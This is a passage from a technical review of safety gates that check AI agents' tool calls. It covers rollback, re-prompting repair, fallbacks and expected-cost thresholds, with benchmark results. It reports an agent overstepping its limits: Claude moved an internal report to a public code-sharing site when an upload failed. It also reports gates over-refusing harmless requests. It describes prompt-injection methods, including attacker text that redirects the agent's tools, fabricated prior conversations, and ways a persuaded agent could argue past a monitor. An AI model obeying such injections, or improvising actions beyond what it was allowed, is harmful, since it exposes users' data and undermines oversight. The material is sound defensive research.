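One of SafeFix's suggestions would be a poor choice for automatic use. It replaces a command that downloads a script and passes it straight to the shell, which is dangerous because nobody reads the script first. The substitute saves the script, prints it and then runs it in one chained command. Because the command doesn't pause after printing, a malicious script could do damage before anyone had read it. A gate that used this substitute would need to stop after printing the script.

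### Rollback and reduced access in SafeHarness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, combine a return to a checkpoint with a gradual loss of tools. Every three steps, the harness saves the file system and the agent's stored memory. If a verifying model concludes that a prompt injection caused a call, the harness blocks the call, restores the latest checkpoint and lowers the agent's access by one level:

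1. no destructive tools;
2. no network tools either;
3. no tools that execute code;
4. reading only.

If the model classifies a call as unsafe but doesn't confirm an injection, the agent loses a level but the harness restores nothing. The agent regains one level after five safe actions in a row.

Reducing an agent's access after an injection makes sense because the attacker's next request may look different. Once a gate has removed the network tools, it doesn't have to detect the next attempt to send data out. But legitimate network calls fail too.

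On average, SafeHarness reduced the attack success rate by about 42% and unsafe behaviour by about 38%, compared with no protection. Those figures cover the whole system, which also filters incoming text and checks tool calls. No test measures the effect of rollback or reduced access separately, and all the tools were simulated. One of the three agent designs stops after five steps, so its agents had little chance to regain lost access. If each step contains one call, an agent that loses a level can't make the five more safe calls it needs to regain that level before the run ends.

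The counts below show how the whole system affected ordinary behaviour in runs without attacks. They are calculated from the percentages Lin and colleagues report for 200 tasks with the model DeepSeek-Chat. "Failed" means the agent gave no meaningful response.

| Agent design | Protection | Safe | Unsafe | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 102 | 93 | 5 |
| Single agent | Safety instruction in the prompt | 117 | 75 | 8 |
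| Single agent | SafeHarness | 131 | 61 | 8 |
| Agent with a critic | None | 90 | 73 | 37 |
| Agent with a critic | Safety instruction in the prompt | 127 | 59 | 14 |
| Agent with a critic | SafeHarness | 95 | 44 | 61 |

SafeHarness did best with the single agent. With the second design, in which a critic reviews each proposed action, it produced the fewest unsafe outcomes but also the most failures. A safety instruction alone gave 32 more safe outcomes with that design. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop in responses to blocked unsafe work, and the 29 fewer unsafe outcomes fit that explanation. But not all of the drop was necessary for safety, since the instruction reduced both unsafe outcomes and failures.

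Even the "safe" column doesn't measure how many tasks were finished, because a correct refusal counts as safe and refusal is the right response to 63% of the full benchmark. An experiment could measure fallbacks directly by blocking some calls from the same flagged set, replacing others, and comparing completed tasks and harm. The results reported for AgentSpec, AgentTrust and SafeHarness don't include that comparison, so the case for substitution rests mainly on reasoning.

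### When the agent doesn't know

After a substitution, the agent may be wrong about the state of its environment. Bauer and colleagues wrote in 2002 that a monitor must signal the program when it suppresses or inserts an action, so that the program can recover. They also noted that some programs can't continue without the result of a suppressed action, such as reading input.

After a block or a rollback, the algorithm that Lin and colleagues publish queries the model again without adding anything to the agent's conversation. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at the start of step 3, the agent edits two files in steps 3 and 4, and the verifying model confirms an injection at step 5. Rollback removes both edits, but the conversation still contains the tool results showing that they succeeded. The agent may then build on code that no longer exists or tell the user that the work is done.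 If the planted instruction is also still in the conversation, the agent may propose the same bad call again.

An honest reply would list the edits the harness has undone. It can leave out the rule that triggered the reversal, which limits what a prompt-injected agent learns about getting past the gate.

Rollback also can't recall a sent email or remove anything already present when the harness saved the checkpoint. In one of Lin and colleagues' attacks, a fabricated conversation before the task appears to authorise dangerous actions, and every checkpoint includes it. Against an agent that builds up reusable skills in memory, this attack still succeeded in 54% of tasks with SafeHarness, compared with 70% without protection.

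### When the agent picks its own fallback

If nobody has specified a substitute in advance, the agent may choose one itself. In another of Anthropic's cases, an internal upload failed and Claude turned to a public code-sharing site, which would have made the report available to colleagues but also exposed it to everyone else. Claude changed plans because of an ordinary failure, not because a gate had flagged the first upload.

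A designer could guard against this by specifying the fallback in advance. For example, the agent could try the internal drive again and, if that fails, save the report locally and tell the user that the upload failed. A preset fallback helps only with failures that the designer foresaw. Agents will improvise in other cases, as they did when they edited state files because a command was missing, so the gate has to cover those actions too.

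*RAIL Guard* (2026) gives some evidence that agents behave better after an explicit warning. In 31 attempts to revise a plan after safety feedback, no agent switched to a different unsafe tool call. With so few attempts, the true rate of such switches could still be around one in ten. Those agents had also been warned about safety, whereas Claude was reacting to a failed upload. A harness could make the two situations more alike by adding a warning to the error message, for example that the report must stay on the company's network.

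## Repair by re-prompting: asking the agent for a corrected call

Repair relies on the agent to correct its own flagged call, so nobody has to write a substitute in advance. It works best on factual mistakes that software can check, such as a wrong file path. When the gate uses a model to judge whether a call is safe, the results depend heavily on which model it uses.

### The repair loop

A repair goes through these steps:

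1. The agent proposes a call, and the detector flags it before the harness runs it.
2. The gate sends the agent feedback, which may be a bare warning or may name the fault and suggest a way around it.
3. The agent proposes a revised call.
4. The detector checks the revised call as it checked the first one. If the call passes, the harness runs it.
5. If the detector flags it again, the gate sends new feedback, and this continues until the agent has used up its retry budget.
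6. When the budget runs out, the gate switches to another response, usually halting the run or turning to a person.

Suppose an agent tries to run the tests in "tests/test_login.py", but the file is in a subfolder. The gate returns a message that no file exists at that path. The agent searches for the file and proposes the command again with the right path, and the harness runs it.

Four projects from 2026 use versions of this loop. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) checks coding agents' calls for factual mistakes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers office work such as email and scheduling. TRIAD, introduced in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), deals with prompt injection and harmful requests. *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests a gate on an agent that operates a desktop computer.

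| System | Feedback to the agent | Proposals checked per step | When the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | The assumption that is false | No separate limit | The task stops at 100 steps |
| Guardian Agent Bench | A list of problems, such as a missing parameter | 3 | The gate blocks the call for good and alerts a person |
| TRIAD | A short analysis with a verdict | 3 | The run ends |
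| OSGuard | A brief reason for the block | 3 | The run ends and counts as a failure |

In the design by Naik and colleagues, the alert includes the full history of the run and the feedback on every failed attempt, so the person has more information than an ordinary permission prompt provides.

### Mistakes that software can look up

Shan and colleagues first studied what happens without a gate, using 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. About 8% of its calls, 9,595 of 120,801, assumed something false about the environment. The agent's only signal of the mistake was the error message that came back. When the agent recovered, it took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In 30.3% of the episodes they traced, the agent never retried the call, continued for a median of 18 more steps and then failed the task. The mistake may not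 have caused all of these failures, since an agent that is already struggling with a task probably makes more such mistakes.

StateMirror looks for false assumptions before the call runs. It works out what the call takes for granted and tests each condition without changing anything. If φ(*a*) is the set of conditions that a call *a* assumes, and *s* is the current state of the workspace, StateMirror flags the call when the set

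*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* ∈ φ(*a*) : *p* is false in *s*}

is not empty. For example, an agent writes a script that imports something called DVC from the package dvc. StateMirror finds the package but nothing in it with that name, and its warning gives that as the problem. In another case, an agent wants to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file, but the search tool treats the number 100 as a file name. The warning is that no such file exists.

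StateMirror lets a call through if it can't tell whether a condition holds. It also lets through some calls whose assumptions are false, because the resulting error can be useful. For example, an agent may run a test to find out whether a package is missing, so it blocks a test command only if the test itself or the program that runs it doesn't exist.

In a controlled test, Shan and colleagues gave agents 100 hallucinated calls with StateMirror's warnings, and the agents corrected 95 of them. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced a missing name with a similar one that was also missing. Seven of the 95 corrections introduced a new mismatch, so 88 of the 100 calls were corrected without introducing another mismatch. In live runs, the agent's first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases.

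The effect on whole tasks was smaller. Shan and colleagues took 79 runs in which StateMirror had found a mistake, replayed each one up to that point and let the agent continue with the gate switched on. Average time fell by 15.8%, from 739 to 623 seconds, and token use fell by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with the gate and 48 without it. The 79 runs came from a sample of 475, so if the other runs used about as many tokens, the token saving over the whole sample would be around 2%.

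Most of StateMirror's warnings were right, even though bad calls were rare. It checked 3,829 calls in 385 tasks and issued 50 warnings. Of the flagged calls, 46 failed as soon as the harness ran them, and the other four give a false positive rate of about 0.1%. On a harder set of suspicious-looking calls from failed runs, it wrongly flagged 5.8% of the good calls and missed 28% of the bad ones.

It is less clear how much the precise warnings contributed to the 95% repair rate. The agents would have received an error message anyway, and such messages often name the missing file. The tests had no comparison group that got a vaguer warning or just tried again. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) describes controls that could settle this. For agents that write robot programs, it compares feedback on the actual failure with a plain retry, feedback from other failures, and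 a fixed template.

*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes a deployed assistant for financial advisers that returns a structured error when the model names a tool that doesn't exist. Hallucinated calls fell from about 8% to under 1%. But Liu had also listed the tools in the prompt and trained the model further, partly on examples of recovering from errors, so it's unknown how much of the drop came from the error messages.

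A failed repair does little harm in these cases. Most of the calls would have failed without changing anything, so the agent loses only some time compared with having no gate.

### Mistakes that a model has to judge

A lookup can't catch every mistake. For example, an agent may make a valid meeting booking without first checking the calendar for conflicts. Naik and colleagues therefore use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each proposed call for bad arguments, skipped steps and redundant or irrelevant actions.

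With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 151 of 580 scenarios failed without the gate. Repair turned 30 of these failures (19.9%) into successes, while the gate wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 scenarios that had succeeded. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, since it would also have turned more of the successes into failures. Scores rose by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points across all six agent models tested. Adding safety instructions to the prompt was less effective for every model and slightly lowered one model's score.

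Four in five of the failures remained. One likely reason is that the gate acts only when the agent proposes a call, so it has nothing to return when the agent skips one. Omitted calls made up 46% of this agent's failures.

The gains may also be smaller outside the benchmark, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, checked the calls and graded the results. A gate that uses the same standard for a correct call as the grader has an advantage it would not have with real users. People agreed with the grader in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

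### TRIAD: proceed, update or refuse

Unsafe calls often occur within legitimate tasks. In one of TRIAD's test cases, a user asks the agent to test an aircraft design in a wind tunnel, and an attacker injects an instruction to ignore the request and use a different tool. If the gate stops the run, it blocks the attack but also prevents the wind-tunnel test.

TRIAD uses a second model, Tri-Guard, to review each step before it runs. Tri-Guard receives the user's task, the history, the list of tools, and the agent's plan and proposed call. It writes a short analysis and gives one of three verdicts:

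- **Proceed:** the harness runs the call.
- **Update:** the gate passes the analysis to the agent, which revises its plan and call. Tri-Guard then checks the revision.
- **Refuse:** the gate tells the agent to call no tools and explain why it can't comply, and the run ends.

Tri-Guard checks up to three proposals per step. If the third also gets an update verdict, the agent writes one more revision, but the run ends without Tri-Guard checking it or the harness executing it.

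Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard on example runs with analyses written by GPT-5.4. The correct verdict was "update" when an injection had taken over a legitimate task and "refuse" when the user's own request was harmful.

Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD with four agent models on Agent Security Bench (ASB), pairing 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. The attacker's text is part of the user's message in a direct injection and arrives in a tool's output in an indirect one. The table averages results across both kinds of attack. Its middle row uses Tri-Guard's base model, before the training that produced Tri-Guard.

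| Gate | Attack success rate | Task success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.45% | 28.45% | 5.3% |
| TRIAD with the untrained model | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 10.42% | 68.60% | 20.4% |

The repair loop was the same in the last two rows. With the untrained model, TRIAD stopped more attacks, but the agents finished slightly fewer tasks than with no gate. The gain in finished tasks therefore came from training the model to ask for a revision instead of refusing.

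The benchmark also makes the rise in finished tasks look larger than it might elsewhere. Its injected text instructs the agent to use only the attacker's tool, so an agent that obeys can't do the user's job. If the attacks didn't interfere with the original task, repair would have fewer failed tasks to recover. The tasks are also short, with most needing only two tool calls.

Small changes in the attacker's wording greatly affected how often attacks succeeded against TRIAD. Under direct injection, an average of 6.5% of attacks succeeded when the injected text began by claiming that the task was complete, compared with 19.6% without that claim. The claim may make it easier to tell where the user's request ends and the attack begins.

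Most repair loops ended quickly, though some ended in refusal. After 93.4% of update verdicts, one revision was enough to get a verdict of proceed or refuse, and only 2.5% used up the budget. With one of the agents, the reviews and revisions added an average of 5.1 seconds to each step.

After a revised call runs, TRIAD keeps that call and its result in the history but removes the rejected plan and its own warning. The injected text stays in the history, so the agent may follow it again at the next step and need another repair. Keeping the warning might prevent this but would make the prompt longer.

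### Specific and generic feedback

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also gives the agent feedback instead of ending the run. Mou and colleagues compared feedback with halting, using the same detector for both. Their tests included ASB and AgentDojo, another prompt injection benchmark. The results below are for GPT-4o as the agent.

| Test | Measure | No gate | Halt | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
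| AgentDojo | Attack success | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo | Task success | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| ASB, direct injection | Attack success | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| ASB, direct injection | Task success | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| ASB, indirect injection | Attack success | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| ASB, indirect injection | Task success | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

Feedback stopped almost as many attacks as halting did, and the agent finished more tasks, though only slightly more under indirect injection. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback because the halting version also filtered incoming text.

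Mou and colleagues then varied the feedback. The agent received either the detector's full output, which covers the history of the run, whether the request is harmful and whether the call is linked to an attack, or only a safety rating. With the full output, 7.0% of indirect injections succeeded and the agent finished 58.1% of tasks. With the rating alone, the figures were 26.0% and 52.5%. Without a gate, 86.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 52.3% of tasks, so the rating alone stopped many attacks but barely changed how many tasks the agent finished.

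ToolSafe did much worse when Sun and colleagues ran it in their own version of ASB. With Kimi-2.5 as the agent, direct injection attacks succeeded 2.99% of the time with ToolSafe and 12.01% with TRIAD. But the agent finished only 4.24% of tasks with ToolSafe, compared with 51.10% with TRIAD and 19.19% with no gate. Under indirect injection, it finished 10.05% of tasks with ToolSafe and 75.14% with TRIAD.

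Sun and colleagues attribute much of this to the feedback. They describe ToolSafe's advice as a generic hint to try safer tools. TRIAD restates the user's goal, identifies the faulty part of the plan and lists the tools the agent has already run. The two accounts of ToolSafe can both be true if its feedback explains the danger in detail but is vague about what to do next.

The detectors also differ, which probably explains more of the gap than the wording of the feedback. When Sun and colleagues put ToolSafe's detector into TRIAD's loop, Kimi-2.5 finished 15.51% of tasks under direct injection. Replacing that detector with Tri-Guard raised the figure to 51.10%. ToolSafe's detector doesn't produce TRIAD's three verdicts, so the agent had to choose between refusing and revising, and it refused in 60% of cases.

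A format mismatch may also have contributed. ToolSafe requires agents to write their tool calls as plain text in a fixed format. GPT-5.1 often didn't do this, so Sun and colleagues left out the combination of GPT-5.1 and ToolSafe. If other models sometimes made the same error, it would have lowered their task success with ToolSafe regardless of the feedback.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests the feedback itself more cleanly. It enforced fixed rules on five small to mid-sized models doing simulated customer service. After a blocked call, some runs got a bare denial, while others got the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. This fuller feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents given it recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% after bare denials. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be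 chance. It rose for four of the models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest.

These recovery rates are far below StateMirror's 95%, even though both gates check facts. A coding agent can usually correct a wrong path by itself, but the customer service agent often lacked something only the customer could provide. Of the 1,702 calls the rules stopped, 338 were changes the customer had not confirmed. Another common fault was acting on an order or account that didn't belong to the customer, which the agent can't fix by rewording the call.

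### Finding the harmful part

Repair can be better than blocking because a flagged call is often one bad step in a legitimate task. It can remove the harmful part and keep the rest. But the gate first has to identify the harmful part, and the tests by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan show that this can be hard.

The researchers adapted 45 desktop tasks so that each offered both a safe route and an unsafe shortcut. In one, a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The browser also holds history from other sites, so clearing everything would fulfill the request but also delete data the user wanted to keep. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on the tasks with and without a gate that used Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

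| Outcome | No gate | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Finished unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after two retries | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The gate made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously finished safely. Most of the unsafe runs were unaffected. The detector was probably the weak point, since the repair loop never starts if the detector accepts a shortcut as normal progress. It correctly classified 79.9% of a wider set of 324 actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, but only 50.0% of 58 actions from tasks with these shortcuts.

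A wrong diagnosis can also stop a legitimate task. Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on AgentHarm, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless requests. Agents refused an average of 16% of the harmless requests with TRIAD, compared with under 2% without it. When Tri-Guard wrongly returns a refuse verdict, the agent gets no chance to revise, so the whole task fails.

Tri-Guard's results on ASB are the best evidence that a model can learn to separate an injection from the task around it. In those cases, the attacker explicitly called for a tool the user's task didn't need. The desktop shortcuts had neither sign, since the unsafe action used the same tools as the task and served the user's stated goal.

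### Getting the agent to use the feedback

Even an accurate warning may not change what the agent does. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, separates several things an agent might do after a failed call. The first two measures are:

- adaptation, the probability that the next call differs from the failed one, *P*(*a*ₜ₊₁ ≠ *a*ₜ | call *t* failed);
- tuning, the probability that the next call succeeds, given that the agent kept the same tool but changed the inputs.

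The other two are switching, which means succeeding with a different tool, and loop escape, which means avoiding repeated identical failures. An agent that keeps changing the call without fixing it can score well on adaptation and badly on tuning. The four failures in StateMirror's controlled test where the agent guessed another missing name fit this pattern.

Small models can repeat a failed call instead of correcting it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that models wrote exactly the same call in 19% of cases after seeing a record of it failing, compared with 0% before, mainly because they tended to copy the call from the transcript. The error message did little to prevent this, and in one set of tests it made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the bad argument again.

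This is a reason to be careful about quoting the rejected call, as TRIAD's update message does. The agents in TRIAD's tests were much larger and rarely got stuck, so copying may matter mainly for small models. A gate for a small model could describe the fault without repeating the call, but the harness would also have to remove the original call from the transcript.

Detailed instructions can make an agent give up. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) compared neutral and guided messages sent to agents after tool failures. The guided message listed the unfinished steps, gave rules for retrying, and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. In every case where the guided agent did worse, it made no further calls, although six tools were still available. The reporting instruction may have caused this, but the test can't separate its effect from that of the rest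 of the message. Feedback that tells an agent when to stop should therefore also specify what to try first.

Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to fully incorporate ToolSafe's feedback, and suggest training the agent and the detector together. Joint training would remove one practical advantage of repair, which is that TRIAD and ToolSafe can work with an agent whose internals the designer can't change.

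### Checking the revised call

An agent that has read the gate's reasons may reword a bad call without improving it, as it may after a denial. The second check therefore has to catch the same fault in a new form.

Factual checks are hard to get around by rewording. If a file doesn't exist, no description of it will satisfy StateMirror. But an agent could still meet the condition in the wrong way, for instance by creating an empty file in place of one that should hold real data. In one of StateMirror's live runs, the agent responded to a warning about a missing module by creating it. This was correct, because the module was part of a test script the agent was writing, but the checker would also have accepted an empty file.

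Sankar and colleagues apply the same principle to permission rules. The gate that enforces the rules checks the company's database and a log of earlier events, so an agent can't get a call approved by claiming that the customer has agreed. The customer has to confirm on a separate screen, and each confirmation covers one exact proposal. With these rules in force, the harness ran no forbidden calls, however often the agent tried.

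This strictness blocks legitimate tasks when the agent cannot obtain the missing permission. In a second set of tests, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but gave them no authority to change anything. Direct prompt injections succeeded in 5.9% of cases, down from 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents received feedback after each denial, but it couldn't help with tasks that required making changes.

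TRIAD's second check is more open to persuasion because Tri-Guard reads the agent's plan along with the call. An agent influenced by an injection could give a better excuse for the same action. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from its classifier's input to prevent this. TRIAD's tests did little to test this weakness, because the injections were fixed texts that contained no instructions for answering a guard's objections. An attacker who knew about the repair loop could add them.

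A program can also write the corrected call itself instead of relying on the agent. Suppose an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend 70 more. Sankar and colleagues' software can search for a similar call that the rules allow, such as spending 40, and prove that it complies. In a replay of 252 calls that the gate had denied because of their arguments, the search found a permitted alternative for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The live system doesn't use this search yet. If it did, it would have a fallback formally guaranteed to follow the rules, but the designer would have to specify which changes still serve the user's purpose, since spending 40 doesn't help someone who needs an item that costs 70.

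## Choosing between blocking, asking, replacing and re-prompting

Each of the four responses can fail, so a designer can choose between them by estimating what each costs on average.

### Comparing expected costs

The comparison needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the flagged call is bad;
- *L*, the loss if a bad call runs;
- *B*, the cost of stopping a good call;
- *c*, the cost of asking the user;
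- *h*, the chance that the user catches a bad call;
- *d*, the chance that the user denies a good one.

The table uses *p* = 0.15, *B* = 20, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.03.

| Response | Expected cost | *L* = 1,000, *h* = 0.136 | *L* = 1,000, *h* = 0.9 | *L* = 50, *h* = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the call anyway | *pL* | 150 | 150 | 7.5 |
| Block | (1 − *p*)*B* | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Ask | *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*dB* | 131.1 | 16.5 | 8.0 |

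The figures for how bad each outcome is are invented. They could be minutes of the user's time, which would mean the serious mistake takes about two working days to put right. The probabilities have some basis in measurements. In the earlier example, about 15% of the 118 flags were right. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts.

For the serious call, asking beats blocking only if the user catches at least about 90% of bad calls. Yan's participants caught 60%, and at that rate asking would cost about 61, more than three times as much as blocking. For the minor call, running it costs slightly less than asking an inattentive user, so the system shouldn't interrupt the user about the flag. If the user catches 60% of bad calls, however, asking costs 4.5, the lowest of the three options.

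*B* depends on how the gate blocks. If the gate halts the session instead of denying one call, *B* might be 200. The loss from blocking would then be 170, more than the loss from running the call.

If the gate cannot ask the user, it should run a flagged call when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). This threshold is 2% for the serious call and 29% for the minor one. It depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, so a designer can set it by judging that running a bad deletion is, say, fifty times worse than blocking a good one. *OverAct* (2026) has a similar result for agents deciding which tools to use.

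The expected loss from a fallback is *psL* + (1 − *p*)*gB*, where *s* is the share of the loss that the substitute still causes, and *g* is the share of *B* that the user still bears when the original call was good. Suppose the gate moves a folder to the trash instead of deleting it. The user can nearly always get the folder back, so *s* might be 0.01, and someone has to empty the trash later, so *g* might be 0.2. The expected loss is then 4.9, far less than from blocking the serious call. If *s* were above about 0.09, though, the expected loss from blocking would be lower.

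The expected loss from repair is *e* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*wB*, where *e* is the loss from the extra model calls, *m* is the chance that a bad call passes the second check and still does the same harm, and *w* is the chance that a good call doesn't survive the revision. With *e* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.3, repair has a lower expected loss than blocking for the serious call only if *m* is below about 8%.

These formulas understate the value of repair for honest mistakes, because they assume that stopping a bad call loses nothing. That assumption is reasonable for a deletion nobody wanted, but if the agent got the path of a test file wrong, the user still wants the tests run. Blocking then loses *B* even when the flag is right, and a successful repair avoids that loss.

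### Two thresholds

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used the same kind of comparison to decide when software should act by itself. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut estimated from the text of each email how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

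If *G* means that the user has this goal and *A* means that the software acts, the expected utility of acting is

*P*(*G*)·*u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *P*(*G*))·*u*(*A*, not *G*).

Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form. Each gives a straight line when plotted against *P*(*G*), and the software should choose the option whose line is highest at the current value of *P*(*G*). This typically produces two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

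The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so LookOut's threshold for acting should be higher. A user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold.

A gate's thresholds are on *p*, the chance that the call is bad. It should run the call below the lower one, ask between them and block above the upper one. Setting the cost formulas equal gives

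lower threshold = (*c* + *dB*) / (*hL* + *dB*),

upper threshold = ((1 − *d*)*B* − *c*) / ((1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *d*)*B*).

The next table shows where asking has the lowest loss of the three options, with *B* and *c* as before. *d* is 0.03 in every row except the first.

| The user | Ask about the serious call if *p* is | Ask about the minor call if *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Is never wrong | 0.1% to 95% | 2% to 95% |
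| Catches 90% of bad calls | 0.2% to 15% | 4% to 75% |
| Catches 60% | 0.3% to 4% | 5% to 47% |
| Catches 13.6% | 1.2% to 2.1% | 22% to 29% |
| Catches 5% | never | never |

Asking a user who always judges correctly is worthwhile for almost any flagged call. But if the user is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, asking is worthwhile only within a range of *p* so narrow that a designer could hardly estimate *p* accurately enough to know when to ask.

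Asking is the best choice for some value of *p* only if

*c* < (*h* − *d*) · *BL*/(*B* + *L*).

The difference *h* − *d* measures how far the user's answers depend on whether the call is bad. The last factor cannot exceed *B*, however large the loss, because the gate can always block the call instead. So higher stakes don't by themselves justify a prompt. If a user refuses 5% of bad calls and 3% of good ones, roughly the rates late in a long session, asking about the serious call makes sense only if the whole interruption takes less than about 24 seconds.

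### The reject option

Classification researchers reached a similar rule earlier. A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer, for example so that a person can decide. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the rule of rejecting a case when the expected loss from answering is higher than a fixed penalty for rejecting.

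A fixed cost suits a person who is always right, like the user in the first row of the table. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced it with the person's expected error on each case and called this learning to defer. In their example, a model that is poor at recognising a rare form of melanoma should still give its own answer, despite its low confidence, if the doctor is even worse at recognising it. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same on every case. The terms with *h* and *d* in the cost formula for asking make the same correction.

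Both approaches need accurate probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A gate's designer has a similar problem, because a detector's score isn't the probability that a flag is right, and that probability may differ between deletions and payments.

### A model trained to execute, ask or refuse

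In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to make a three-way choice about each tool call. The model receives the user's task, any stored user preferences, the earlier steps and the proposed call. A list of fourteen patterns determines the correct choice. "Ask" covers calls with a missing amount or recipient, an unclear target, second-hand authority, an unchecked assumption or a single irreversible effect. "Refuse" covers calls such as those that leak data, steal credentials or destroy audit records.

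The model gives a probability to each option, *p*<sub>E</sub>, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub>, and the gate applies this rule:

1. Refuse if *p*<sub>R</sub> is at least as large as both of the others.
2. Otherwise, execute if *p*<sub>E</sub>/(*p*<sub>E</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>) is at least τ.
3. Otherwise, ask.

An operator can raise τ to get more questions or lower it to get fewer, and neither change affects refusals.

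The data consist of 9,203 labelled steps. About half come from agents working on real software that Chen and colleagues hosted themselves, including a code server, a password manager and a health-records system. The rest come from five public benchmarks. The table gives results on the 1,436 test steps, with τ set to 0.68. The F1 score combines the share of "ask" cases a model found with the share of its questions that were right.

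| Model | Accuracy | Asked when it should execute | Executed when it should ask | F1 for "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.05% | 4.96% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.9% | 6.7% | 80.1% | 24.5% |

All 18 general models were weak at choosing "ask", with F1 scores from 21% to 65%. Most erred towards running the call, but the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, chose "ask" for 81% of the calls it should have executed.

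Part of the gap comes from the labels. Safety Sentry was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the fourteen patterns, while the general models got only a short summary of the criteria. Two language models wrote the labels, and Chen and colleagues settled the cases where the models disagreed. They also audited the whole test set and report 92% human agreement on it. But if both models made the same mistake in the training data, it could have gone unnoticed. Safety Sentry's accuracy is about as high as that agreement figure, so some of its remaining errors may be cases where the label is disputable.

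Labelling a call "ask" also assumes that asking works. No users answered the questions in these tests, so the 4.96% measures how often the model skipped a question that the criteria called for, not how many bad calls the questions would have stopped. A gate that follows the criteria would ask an exhausted user about an irreversible payment, although the cost model might favour blocking it.

Chen and colleagues chose τ = 0.68 because it gave the lowest sum of the two error rates, which treats asking a needless question as equal to skipping a necessary one. The same method gave 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system, and they take this as a sign that riskier services call for more caution. But neither value accounts for the harm a leaked password would do, so an operator may need a still higher τ for the password manager.

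No reasonable threshold τ will catch an error the model makes with high confidence. In one test, a colleague said that a data-protection officer had approved giving him administrator rights. Safety Sentry should have chosen "ask", but it gave "execute" a probability of 0.892 and "ask" 0.073. The gate would have switched to "ask" only if τ had been above 0.92.

Safety Sentry did less well on an email service that was not in its training. Its accuracy fell to 85.4%, and it asked for confirmation on 16.5% of the calls it should have executed. It was better than the general models at using notes about the user. For example, when an agent proposes sharing a file through a public link with no password, Safety Sentry asks for confirmation when the user's notes require a password for that file, and executes the call when the notes approve such a link in advance. On test pairs where the notes changed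 the right answer, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the notes to 56.5% with them, while Safety Sentry's fell from 88.4% to 87.0%.

### "When unsure, ask the user"

The usual argument for asking the user to confirm a tool call is that the user can decide when the detector's result is uncertain. This assumes that the user has information the detector lacks, is available and paying attention, and can be interrupted without much disruption.

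Users do know more about what they meant. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the available information fits more than one answer, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. "Clean up old branches" is ambiguous, and the user can say which branches. But if a gate flags a command because the tool was not in the detector's training data, the user may be no better able than the detector to judge it.

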